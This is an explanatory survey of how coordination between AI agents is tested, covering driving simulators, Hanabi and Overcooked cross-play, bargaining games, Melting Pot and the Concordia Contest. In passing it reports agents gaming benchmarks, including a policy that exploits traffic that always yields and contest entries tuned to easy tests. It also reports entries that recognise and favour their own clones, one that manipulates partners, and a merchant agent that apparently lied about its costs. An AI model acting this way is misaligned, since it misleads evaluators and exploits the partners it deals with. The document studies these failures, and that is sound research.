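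Testers can tell which car yielded by comparing each car's run with one in which it drives alone. Suppose the side-road car would have reached the crossing point at 11.0 seconds on an empty road but reached it at 13.5 seconds, while the main-road car lost no time. The side-road car then yielded 2.5 seconds, as the priority rule requires. This comparison needs a second simulation, which is easy to run for simulated cars but impossible for a recorded meeting between real drivers.

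### What controls the other cars

The validity of such a comparison depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves. The simplest option is to replay recorded trajectories, but replayed cars can't react to the tested car. Suppose the recorded human driver entered a junction after 3 seconds with another car close behind. If the tested car hesitates, the replayed car behind it doesn't brake and runs into it. The test then records a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided, which makes a cautious car look reckless.

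Motional's nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software, can run the same scene with replayed cars or with rule-based cars that react to the gap ahead, using a formula to set their speed. The reactive cars brake for a vehicle in their lane, but the formula has no rule for taking turns. An aggressive car may crash into the replayed traffic yet get through the reactive traffic every time because the other cars stop for it. A high score with reactive traffic could therefore mean that the software negotiates well, or that it has learned to exploit traffic that always yields.

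CARLA, an open driving simulator, also uses rule-based traffic. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios*, the list for its public leaderboard, includes left turns across oncoming traffic, merging onto a highway and making way for an emergency vehicle. The descriptions usually fix in advance who should yield. An exception is the junction without signals, where the tested car has to negotiate with others and the first vehicle to enter has priority. This rule settles most encounters, but it lets a car gain priority by edging in early, and it doesn't cover two cars entering at the same moment. In another scenario, the tested car has to move into the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle. This is fairly similar to the narrow street, except that the obstacle is on only one side and the oncoming traffic has more right to the lane.

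*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) describes SMARTS, another simulator, as having a large set of ready-made human driving behaviours for testing autonomous vehicles. The variety helps, because a car that gets through only when others are timid will do worse among impatient drivers, but the designers still chose the background drivers.

Learned drivers are the most ambitious option. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge tests how realistic such simulated traffic is. Entrants generate 32 eight-second continuations of a recorded scene and score well if the range of outcomes matches what real road users did. Time to collision is one of the features compared, but here it measures realism rather than safety. Better simulated drivers would make every closed-loop test more convincing. But if the recordings of human drivers contain few standoffs between driverless cars, an entry can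 score very well without ever producing one.

Nocturne puts many learned drivers in the same scene. It takes nine-second recordings of real traffic, leaves out scenes with traffic lights, and removes pedestrians and cyclists. That leaves 134,453 scenes, mostly at roundabouts, junctions without signals, larger roads and car parks. All vehicles follow the recording for the first second, and then the learned driver takes control of up to 20 of them. Each controlled vehicle sees only what is within 80 m, inside a 120-degree cone, and not hidden by other vehicles. Its goal is to reach the human driver's final position within eight seconds, at nearly the same speed and heading.

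The time limit is needed because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, cars could otherwise solve every scene by creeping forwards. But it also makes success depend on the order in which the human drivers went. A car that waits for another may miss its goal if the human driver it replaces went first, even when waiting was reasonable.

The best learned driver reached its goal in 71.7% of cases and collided with a vehicle or a road edge in 20.3%. A driver trained to imitate recordings of human drivers reached its goal in 25.3% of cases and collided in 38.2%. Replaying the recordings themselves gave a collision rate of 4.9%, probably because of flaws in the data, such as a road edge drawn across a real opening. About a quarter of the vehicles had a recorded path that crossed at least one other vehicle's path. As the number of these crossings increased and the learned drivers had to deal with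 one another more, their success rate fell steeply and their collision rate rose.

Vinitsky and colleagues also checked whether separate training runs had produced incompatible habits. They tested every pair of five runs of their best driver on the same 100 scenes. In each scene, one run controlled half of the vehicles and the other controlled the rest. *Nocturne* reports in an appendix that there was no apparent coordination problem at this level of skill, but warns that one might emerge as drivers improve and settle on arbitrary conventions for breaking ties.

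That warning is important because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate clash. If a quarter of vehicles have a meeting that matters, and about half of those meetings are between drivers from different runs, only about one vehicle in eight is affected. If incompatible habits made an additional 10% of those vehicles fail, the overall failure rate would rise by only 1.25 percentage points. The margin reported for the ordinary collision rate is already 0.8 points either way, and drivers that crash in a fifth of cases can fail for many other reasons.

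The narrow street experiment offers some evidence about more skilled drivers. Killing's drivers failed in only about 1% of meetings, every run contained an encounter that mattered, and pairing drivers from different training runs did no visible harm. But the scene was easier, with only two cars that observed each other and could revise their decisions several times a second. Neither experiment shows that highly skilled drivers in dense traffic would avoid the problem, let alone drivers trained by separate companies. A stronger test would count only the meetings in which one car has to yield, and compare drivers from the same training run with drivers from different ones.

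### Two real standoffs

The standoffs in Miami Beach and Austin mentioned at the start give a rough idea of what these tests would catch. Both cars in Miami Beach were Waymos, so self-play in a closed-loop simulator could in principle have produced their standoff if the tester had included nearly symmetrical starting positions and set a time limit. Killing's rule-based drivers failed in a similar position. A test with replayed traffic would have missed the standoff, because the other car would have driven off as it did in the recording. Nocturne would have registered two missed goals, but an eight-second run is too short to distinguish a slightly long hesitation from a street that stays blocked.

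The Austin standoff, in which a Zoox backed up while a Waymo kept advancing, is harder to reproduce. Cars in the narrow-street test can't choose to reverse, so they can't get into this position. The test also has no third moving vehicle and doesn't pair cars from different developers. The hallway in SMGLib has the right shape, but SMGLib's published comparison covers only two robots at a time.

Near-collision measures probably wouldn't have detected a problem in Austin. A car creeping at 0.5 m/s towards a stopped car 3 m away is still 6 seconds from a collision. A plain success rate would count both cars as failures, although one had yielded and the other hadn't used the space this gave it. The influence score might have detected the difference, because the Zoox probably wouldn't have reversed on an empty street.

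To reproduce the Austin case, a tester would need to run both companies' driving software on the same simulated street for several minutes, with reversing allowed and other vehicles in the way. The simulation would only show that a standoff can happen under those conditions, not how often it happens on real streets.

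## Partners trained separately: Hanabi, Overcooked and bargaining games

Anyone with a game and some computing power can train a dozen agents separately and pair them with one another, while few testers can put two companies' driving software on the same simulated street. Most research of this kind uses games in which all players share one score. Conflicting interests can't explain a failure in these games, so either the agents play badly or they misunderstand each other.

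### The cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix separates these two explanations. The tester trains several agents independently, usually by running the same program with different random starting values, and pairs each agent with itself and with every other agent. Rows show the agent in the first seat and columns show the agent in the second, so the diagonal holds the self-play scores and all other cells hold cross-play scores. If the diagonal scores are low, the agents are bad at the game. If the diagonal scores are high and the rest are low, the agents are good at the game, but only with the partner they trained with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between self-play and cross-play as the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells.

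A matrix of 12 agents has 12 self-play cells and 132 cross-play cells. Each agent appears in 22 of the 132, so one very bad partner can pull down the average. Cross-play scores also tend to cluster, because two agents' habits are often either compatible or incompatible, so the average can be a score that hardly any pair achieves.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everybody's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The group loses a life for each card played out of order, and the game ends after three lost lives.

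Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so it helps if a hint conveys more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". Agents that train together can settle on such a code because it raises their score. But the rules give no reason to choose blue over red, so agents from another training run may learn a different code.

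Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much this matters. They tested SAD, then the leading learning method for Hanabi, with and without an auxiliary task that trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable. They also tested both versions with and without their own method, other-play. They trained 12 agents with each combination, using four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

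| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods score within 0.2 points of one another in self-play, which gives a tester no reason to prefer any of them, but their cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22. In one failing pair of SAD agents, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

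Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They scored an average of 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of those games, respectively. Both agents played the same 20 decks, and the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of them and tied on two.

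These averages depend on a scoring choice. Hu and colleagues let players keep their points after losing the last life, whereas other Hanabi research, such as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), scores such a game as zero. Under the stricter rule, only 15% of the games with the self-play agent would have kept their points, so its average couldn't have exceeded 3.75.

The self-play agent in the human test had also averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, yet it did badly with people. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easy-to-run proxy, which seems right. An agent that can't work with others trained the same way is unlikely to work with an unfamiliar partner, but success with them is much weaker evidence that it can.

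### How other-play removes arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues explain other-play with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever, and they earn 1 point if they pick the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they match a tenth of the time and earn 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, choosing at random among the other nine earns 1/9, or about 0.11, on average, while choosing the odd one earns 0.9, provided the partner reasons the same way. Self-play never leads to this choice, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the levers worth 1 point.

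Ordinary self-play trains a pair of strategies to maximise their expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random rearrangement. If one agent hints "blue", its partner may see any of the five colours, so a code that gives blue a special meaning works only a fifth of the time and training does not favour it.

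Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can't do better with another method. The proof assumes the two sides have no shared labels. Other-play lets the designers avoid agreeing on what a blue hint means, but they still have to agree to use it.

Other-play also fails to remove some private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing however the colours are rearranged. In the table, removing the worst of the 12 agents trained with SAD and other-play raises the average score from 15.32 to 18.28, which implies that this agent averaged only about half a point when paired with the others.

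Somebody also has to tell the program which relabellings leave the game unchanged. That is easy for card colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard in general. They instead train agents at successive levels, each learning to play with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) still uses relabelling, but has the program learn which relabellings to use.

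### Overcooked and human partners

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and fill orders for soup. Both can see everything, so they don't need coded hints, but they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) introduced a simple version of the game as a test. Agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker, and the better agents did better because they adapted to what the human did.

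Later methods train an agent with more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. Only CoMeDi, an agent whose training deliberately produces partners with different conventions, did better, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). A test this small, in a single kitchen, is weak evidence that any agent is a better partner than a human expert.

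*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that AI agents generally score lower with humans than with other AI agents, and attributes this to differences in how well the participants knew the game. It also counts collisions between the cooks per soup delivered, which is useful because two pairs can serve the same number of soups even if one pair collides more often.

### The state of results in 2025 and 2026

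The original problem is close to solved for agents trained specifically for Hanabi. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods for playing with strangers score above 24 points, while experienced human players score above 20. But these methods assume that all designers have agreed to train their agents the same way.

Two companies using the same training method would still write their own code. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying technical details of a program that used other-play. They trained eight agents with each of 22 versions and discarded 11 versions whose agents played too poorly with copies of themselves. In a cooperative game called Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. This supports the usual practice of varying only the random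 starting values, but the test covered one game and one method, and the same team wrote all the versions.

Language models, by contrast, can play from a written description of the rules without training on the game. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of the model Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored between the two, without the collapse seen in the SAD agents. Perhaps models that have learned from similar text already share some conventions. But the evidence is preliminary, and the language models play far worse than the SAD agents, so their scores had less room to fall.

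Hayler and colleagues used nine much simpler games to find out where language models go wrong. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees which of the two animals is on her side of a wall, and Bob has to guess it. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light for Bob without losing points. She can also remove the wall, which deducts 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, so the pair is sure to score 5. Or she can end the game, and the pair scores 1. If both players know what the light means, using it earns 10 points. With a stranger, it could equally well mean cat or dog, so a guess based on it earns 0 on average, and removing the wall is the best choice.

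Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean cat. This worked with a copy of itself but failed with GPT-5.2, which in one recorded game took the light to mean dog. Each model treated its own reading as the natural one. Translating the game can also break such a code. Some programs that models wrote for the game relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

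Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, removed it in only 6% to 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it when set to reason briefly, but removed it 74% of the time at its high reasoning setting.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave both players a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a serious coordination failure when each model played with a copy of itself.

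| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With instruction | GPT-5.2 | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The instruction can be harmful in Brittle Bridge, where the bridge collapses if both agents stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to go first. The instruction discourages arbitrary roles like this, and some pairs deadlocked, with each agent waiting for the other to step on. The instruction also made agents too cautious in a ten-round game related to Cat & Dog, where they have time to work out a code. Grok's average there fell from 96 points to the guaranteed 50.

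Narrow Tunnel resembles two cars meeting in a narrow street, but its low failure rates are less encouraging than they look. If both agents enter the narrow part together, the game blocks the move and they lose a turn. There is no other penalty for a crash, so they can keep trying until one happens to wait. The rates also cover only self-play.

### When partners prefer different outcomes

Players who share a score may still want different things, and the score doesn't show this. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who prefers to cook tomato soup and an agent that ignores this preference, adds onions and spoils the order. Both players still receive the same reward from the game, whereas in a bargaining problem their rewards differ too.

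Suppose two agents each choose one of two agreements. The first is worth 4 to agent A and 2 to agent B, the second is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If each training run settles on one agreement at random and sticks to it, the joint score in self-play is always 6. Two agents from different runs match half the time, so their joint score averages 3, although each pair scores either 6 or 0. The average from a small cross-play matrix can also be misleading. With four runs, two for each agreement, every agent matches only one of its three possible partners, so the cross-play average is 2 instead of 3.

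A shared coin toss would settle this game fairly, as it would in the narrow passage. Stastny and colleagues argue that the serious problems arise when the players' positions differ. Even then, some outcomes can be ruled out. If the choice were between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial principle would favour the second pair, which has a smaller total and leaves the worse-off player with less. But in the game introduced earlier, where the payoffs are either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, reasonable principles support different outcomes.

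Methods that succeed in ordinary social dilemmas don't have to deal with partners who have different ideas of fairness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, cooperation means the same thing to both sides, so an agent can reward it and punish anything else. In the bargaining game, the same strategy can lead an agent to punish a partner that is trying to be fair in a different way.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning methods. The first, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's learning affects its partner's. The second is a form of tit-for-tat that aims for the best outcome under a chosen fairness principle and punishes a partner that departs from it. Agents trained with either method usually cooperated in cross-play in ordinary dilemmas. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives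 the average payoffs in the repeated bargaining game.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same training run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, different runs, both maximise the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, different runs, both avoid inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one maximises the total, one avoids inequality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

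Separate training did almost no harm to tit-for-tat agents when both followed the same principle, but they got nothing when their principles differed. LOLA has no explicit principle, but agents from separate runs still clashed, which halved their joint payoff.

Such a test is hard to score fairly, because counting only the players' total payoff favors one principle over the others. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave full marks to any outcome that was best under at least one of the principles in the experiment.

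They also built a more complex game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins take both agents to collect and benefit one agent more than the other. An agent concerned with equality would let the disadvantaged player take a coin of its own now and then, but a tit-for-tat agent that maximised the total sometimes treated this as cheating and retaliated. The evidence for LOLA is weaker in this game because its runs mostly reached similar, fairly equal outcomes, so sorting them by principle made little difference.

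The games were small, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators often don't know. The experiments show that the problem can occur and what causes it, but not how often it would occur between commercial agents.

One remedy is for the developers to agree on a principle beforehand, though this becomes harder as systems grow more complex. Stastny and colleagues also propose an agent that has a list of acceptable principles. If it detects that its partner is following a different principle on the list, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed principles. In their tests, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

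But a flexible agent can lose out to a stubborn one. In the working draft's version, the agents announce which principles they accept before playing. If both accept both principles, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the largest total, and player 2 can raise its own to 2 by accepting only equality, as long as the other still accepts both. If both narrow their lists this way, they get nothing. These payoffs have the same structure as Chicken, so the agents still face a standoff, now over how stubborn to be instead of which agreement to choose. In a game of pure coordination, by contrast, an agent loses nothing by accepting every option.

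Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose each agreement is a Nash equilibrium and each agent insists on the one it prefers. Player 1 can't get more than 2 from a partner that insists on equality, because otherwise it would gain by departing from the equal agreement. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't get more than 1. Their joint payoff is therefore at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 if either had given way.

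## Unfamiliar groups: Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest

Cross-play usually pairs an agent with one stranger. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a collection of about 85 tests for groups of two to sixteen agents. The paper uses the example of a company's driverless cars, which share the road with many vehicles at once. At launch, they are a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets, but they may soon be the majority if they sell well.

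Each test combines a game world with a background population of agents, which researchers at DeepMind trained in advance to behave in particular ways. Developers can train their own agents in the game world for as long as they like, but those agents don't meet the background population until the test, when they can no longer train. The score is the average reward that the developers' agents collect, and the background population's rewards don't count.

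Leibo and colleagues call the tested agents residents when they outnumber the background population and visitors when they are outnumbered. Some tests instead fill every place with copies of one agent, to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

### One game, as a minority and as a majority

In a game called Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they pick. The apples grow near a river that steadily gets dirtier, and when it gets too dirty, they stop growing. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river, which earns nothing, so the game is a social dilemma.

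In one test, the three agents being tested visit four partners who spend most of their time cleaning and rarely eat. Leibo and colleagues write that the visitors should eat and leave the cleaning to the partners. If the orchard produces 700 apples and the three visitors take them all, their score is 233. If all seven players take equal shares, the score falls to 100, although the group still gets 700 apples.

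In another scenario, the tested agents hold four of the seven places, and their three partners only eat. If none of the four cleans, the apples soon run out. The tested agents can score well only by doing work that also feeds the three free riders.

The table gives average rewards in these two tests and in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, eight players move around collecting tokens for cooperating or defecting, and score points when they meet. V-MPO is the learning method that did best overall. Leibo and colleagues trained one version of it on each agent's own reward and another on shared rewards. To get a rough upper limit, they also trained a selfish agent directly on each test, with partners that the other agents first meet in the test.

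| Test | Tested agents | V-MPO, own reward | V-MPO, shared reward | Selfish agent trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, partners clean | 3 of 7 | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Clean Up, partners only eat | 4 of 7 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, partners cooperate | 1 of 8 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, partners defect | 6 of 8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of one agent | 8 of 8 | 7.2 | 18.3 | – |

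Agents trained selfishly got twice as many apples as either version of V-MPO when placed among cleaners, and none when placed among free riders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents that had shared rewards did well with copies of themselves, but a lone visitor among cooperators scored 21.3 if it was selfish and 6.0 if it wasn't. Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor there aims to exploit the cooperators. Two agents can therefore reach the same average over such tests, one by helping others and the other by exploiting them.

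Leibo and colleagues respond that they want one clear main score for comparing learning methods. For anyone thinking of using the agents in practice, they propose further measures, including the partners' average reward and how equally the partners share it. Partners earned more on average with agents trained on shared rewards, even though those agents scored lower overall. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent has to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation. Testing for that balance is reasonable, but it isn't the same as testing for cooperativeness.

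Some of the tests reward yielding. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players replant berries, which ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. The tested agents get twice as much for red berries as for other colours. When four tested agents join twelve partners who plant green, their best choice is to give up on red. When fifteen tested agents play with a single green planter, they should zap it with a beam to stop it. An agent therefore has to notice whether it is on the smaller side, and give way if it is.

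### A contest won with hand-written rules

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou and Vezhnevets, 2022) added games in which players have different roles. Researchers used the collection for a 2023 contest, which *Melting Pot Contest* describes as a test of how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round had 51 tests they hadn't seen.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score*. They labelled each test with the cooperative abilities it required, then used each entry's scores to estimate its strength in each ability. They found that the top entries were more likely to do well in tests that required none of these abilities, and that some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The winner used hard-coded rules tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading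 team optimised for tests in which cooperation hardly mattered.

The organisers' *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the tested agents' rewards with their partners' and supports using other measures alongside the main score.

### The same design in written scenarios

In the next contest, agents conversed instead of moving figures on a map. The proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, called for language-model agents that could cooperate despite competing interests, different values and misunderstandings. The contest took place in autumn 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

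Concordia is a program for simulating social situations in text. The organisers' announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, compares Concordia's worlds to tabletop role-playing games. An agent receives a written description of its surroundings and writes what it wants to do. A referee called the Game Master decides the result and describes it to the players. A scoring program that also uses a language model then turns the outcome into points.

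There were five games. The table includes the abilities that the designers expected each to require.

| Game | Situation | Expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
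| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning their usual wage | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

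Every contestant's agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, so that teams with more money couldn't win by using a better one. Contestants wrote the code around the model, such as a memory, a calculator or a list of questions for it to consider before acting.

For the evaluation, the organisers kept the five games but changed the times, places and numbers of players to create 14 new scenarios. They also introduced new partners based on familiar human types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn negotiator and the person who cooperates only if others do. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority.

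To avoid Melting Pot's problem with exploitation, Smith and colleagues designed most combinations of game and partners so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. A few evaluation scenarios included uncooperative partners to check whether agents could protect themselves.

### Scores and weaknesses

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely by scenario, and the average in one was close to 0.9.

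Bad play doesn't explain all of the shortfall from 1, because even a perfect negotiator may be unable to reach the theoretical maximum if a partner refuses every reasonable offer. Comparing entrants with a simple agent in the same scenarios is more informative. The organisers included a baseline called the rational agent, which came 16th of 26. Only five entrants did significantly better, so most teams' extra code brought little or no clear benefit.

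Smith and colleagues also found that scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that the designers expected to require persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The designers had listed these abilities before the contest began, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit the results.

However, the abilities are hard to separate from the games. Persuasion is listed for every game except Haggling, so an apparent weakness in persuasion could mean only that Haggling was easier. Convention following is listed only for Reality Show, while coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination. With eight abilities and five games, the scores alone can't show which ability was lacking, and the answer depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions. The evidence that agents did worse in some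 games than in others is much stronger than the evidence for why.

### How the ranking method affected the result

The main ranking used Elo, the rating system from chess, which counts which agent did better in each comparison but not by how much. Smith and colleagues chose it because random settings made raw scores hard to compare between scenarios. They warn that Elo can be unstable when agents have similar ratings, as they did here. The leader had 1,588 points and the fifth-placed agent had 1,562. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the leader would do better than the fifth-placed agent about 54% of the time.

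They therefore recalculated the ranking with several voting methods, which treat the scenarios like voters and the agents like candidates. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for each rival it beats in a majority of comparisons. Ranked Pairs starts with the most lopsided results and builds an order that fits as many of them as possible. Maximal lotteries select an agent, or a random mix of agents, that no rival beats on average. An experimental version counts each run of a scenario as a separate vote.

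The table shows where each method placed the five agents that reached the final, along with the baseline. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Run by run | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
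| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

MegaMind is the only agent that every method places first or second. Smith and colleagues write that the top three agents were consistently the strongest under every method, but their tables show one of the three, Super Agent, in sixth place under Copeland's method.

The choice of ranking method also affected who won the contest. The winning agent, cgcal, came fourth by Elo in the first round. If the organisers had used Ranked Pairs to pick five finalists, cgcal would have come eighth and missed the final.

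No ranking method is best for every purpose. Suppose agent A beats agent B by 0.02 in two scenarios and loses to it by 0.30 in a third. A wins two to one if each scenario counts as one vote, but B has the higher average score. B is the better choice for someone worried about rare, severe failures, and A for someone who will only use the agent in scenarios like the first two.

The change of partners had an even larger effect. In the final, the agents played with one another instead of with the organisers' partners, and MegaMind, previously first, came last under Elo, behind the baseline. The voting methods all placed it fourth of six, with the baseline last. Elo and the voting methods agreed on the first three places, so cgcal's victory in the final looks solid.

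The teams' descriptions suggest a possible reason. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground with other agents while still pursuing its own profit. An agent built to counter predictable partners may do worse against other carefully designed agents. This is a guess based on six agents, and nobody tested it by changing one part of MegaMind at a time.

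### Does the contest measure general cooperative intelligence?

Smith and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "measures general cooperative intelligence". They base their definition of cooperative intelligence on a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They add a wide range of partners and restrict the goals to those that bring mutual gains. They say the contest could only approximate this ideal because time and computing power were limited.

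It is harder to defend calling the measured ability "general". The evaluation used new versions of five games that contestants had practised for two months. Even so, several contestants reported that their agents scored much higher in practice than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents had overfitted, meaning that their designers had tuned them too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, the low scores don't establish a limit to how well language models can cooperate. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that 14 text-only scenarios cover a small part of the situations that agents may meet. MegaMind's fall in the final also suggests that a high score with one set of partners may not carry over to another, even in the same games.

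It is also unclear how far the score measures cooperation. The paper's formal protocol scores an agent by how many players in the group cooperate with one another, but its description of the contest bases scores on individual returns. If individual returns count, the score partly measures hard bargaining. Suppose a crate of apples is worth 1 coin to the seller and 5 to the buyer. A sale at any price in between creates a surplus of 4 coins, but a seller who gets 4 coins gains three times as much as one who gets 2.

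The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Ranking agents by individual return directly measures how well they achieve their own goals, but it measures whether they promote social welfare only if agents that earn more in the scenarios also raise social welfare. The organisers could check whether this holds by also publishing the partners' average returns, as Leibo and colleagues did for Melting Pot.

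Some entrants looked for advantages that had little to do with cooperating with strangers. When the tested agents are in the majority, most of an agent's partners run the same code as it does. Secret AIgent was designed to detect its own clones and cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategy depending on whether it had recognised other Sherlocks. Neither did well, finishing 20th and 23rd by Elo, but the trick might work with a more capable model. Another entry tried to manipulate its partners by repeating their statements in altered form. Its designers described the contest as zero-sum, nearly the opposite of what the organisers intended.

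Language models also influence the results at every stage. The paper names only Gemma 2 9B as the contest's official model, so the Game Master presumably ran on it as well. If a worker says that she "stands with" the strikers but also goes to her bench, the Game Master has to decide whether she is on strike, and the whole group's scores may depend on the answer. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce relevant output, which they say limits what they can conclude about cooperation. They used a single model for reasons of cost and fairness between teams. This does make the comparison fairer, but an agent's ranking could still depend on how well its writing style suits one particular Game Master, and the contest never ran the same agents under a different one.

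In the supplementary analysis, Smith and colleagues had a language model describe how agents had behaved, and its judgments could be lenient. One agent, playing a merchant, said she had paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, then offered them for one and a half and later one and a quarter. Either she was selling at a loss or she had lied about the cost. The model's summary praised her adaptability, patience and cooperative intent. These descriptions didn't affect the ranking, but they are part of the paper's evidence that successful agents were also cooperative.

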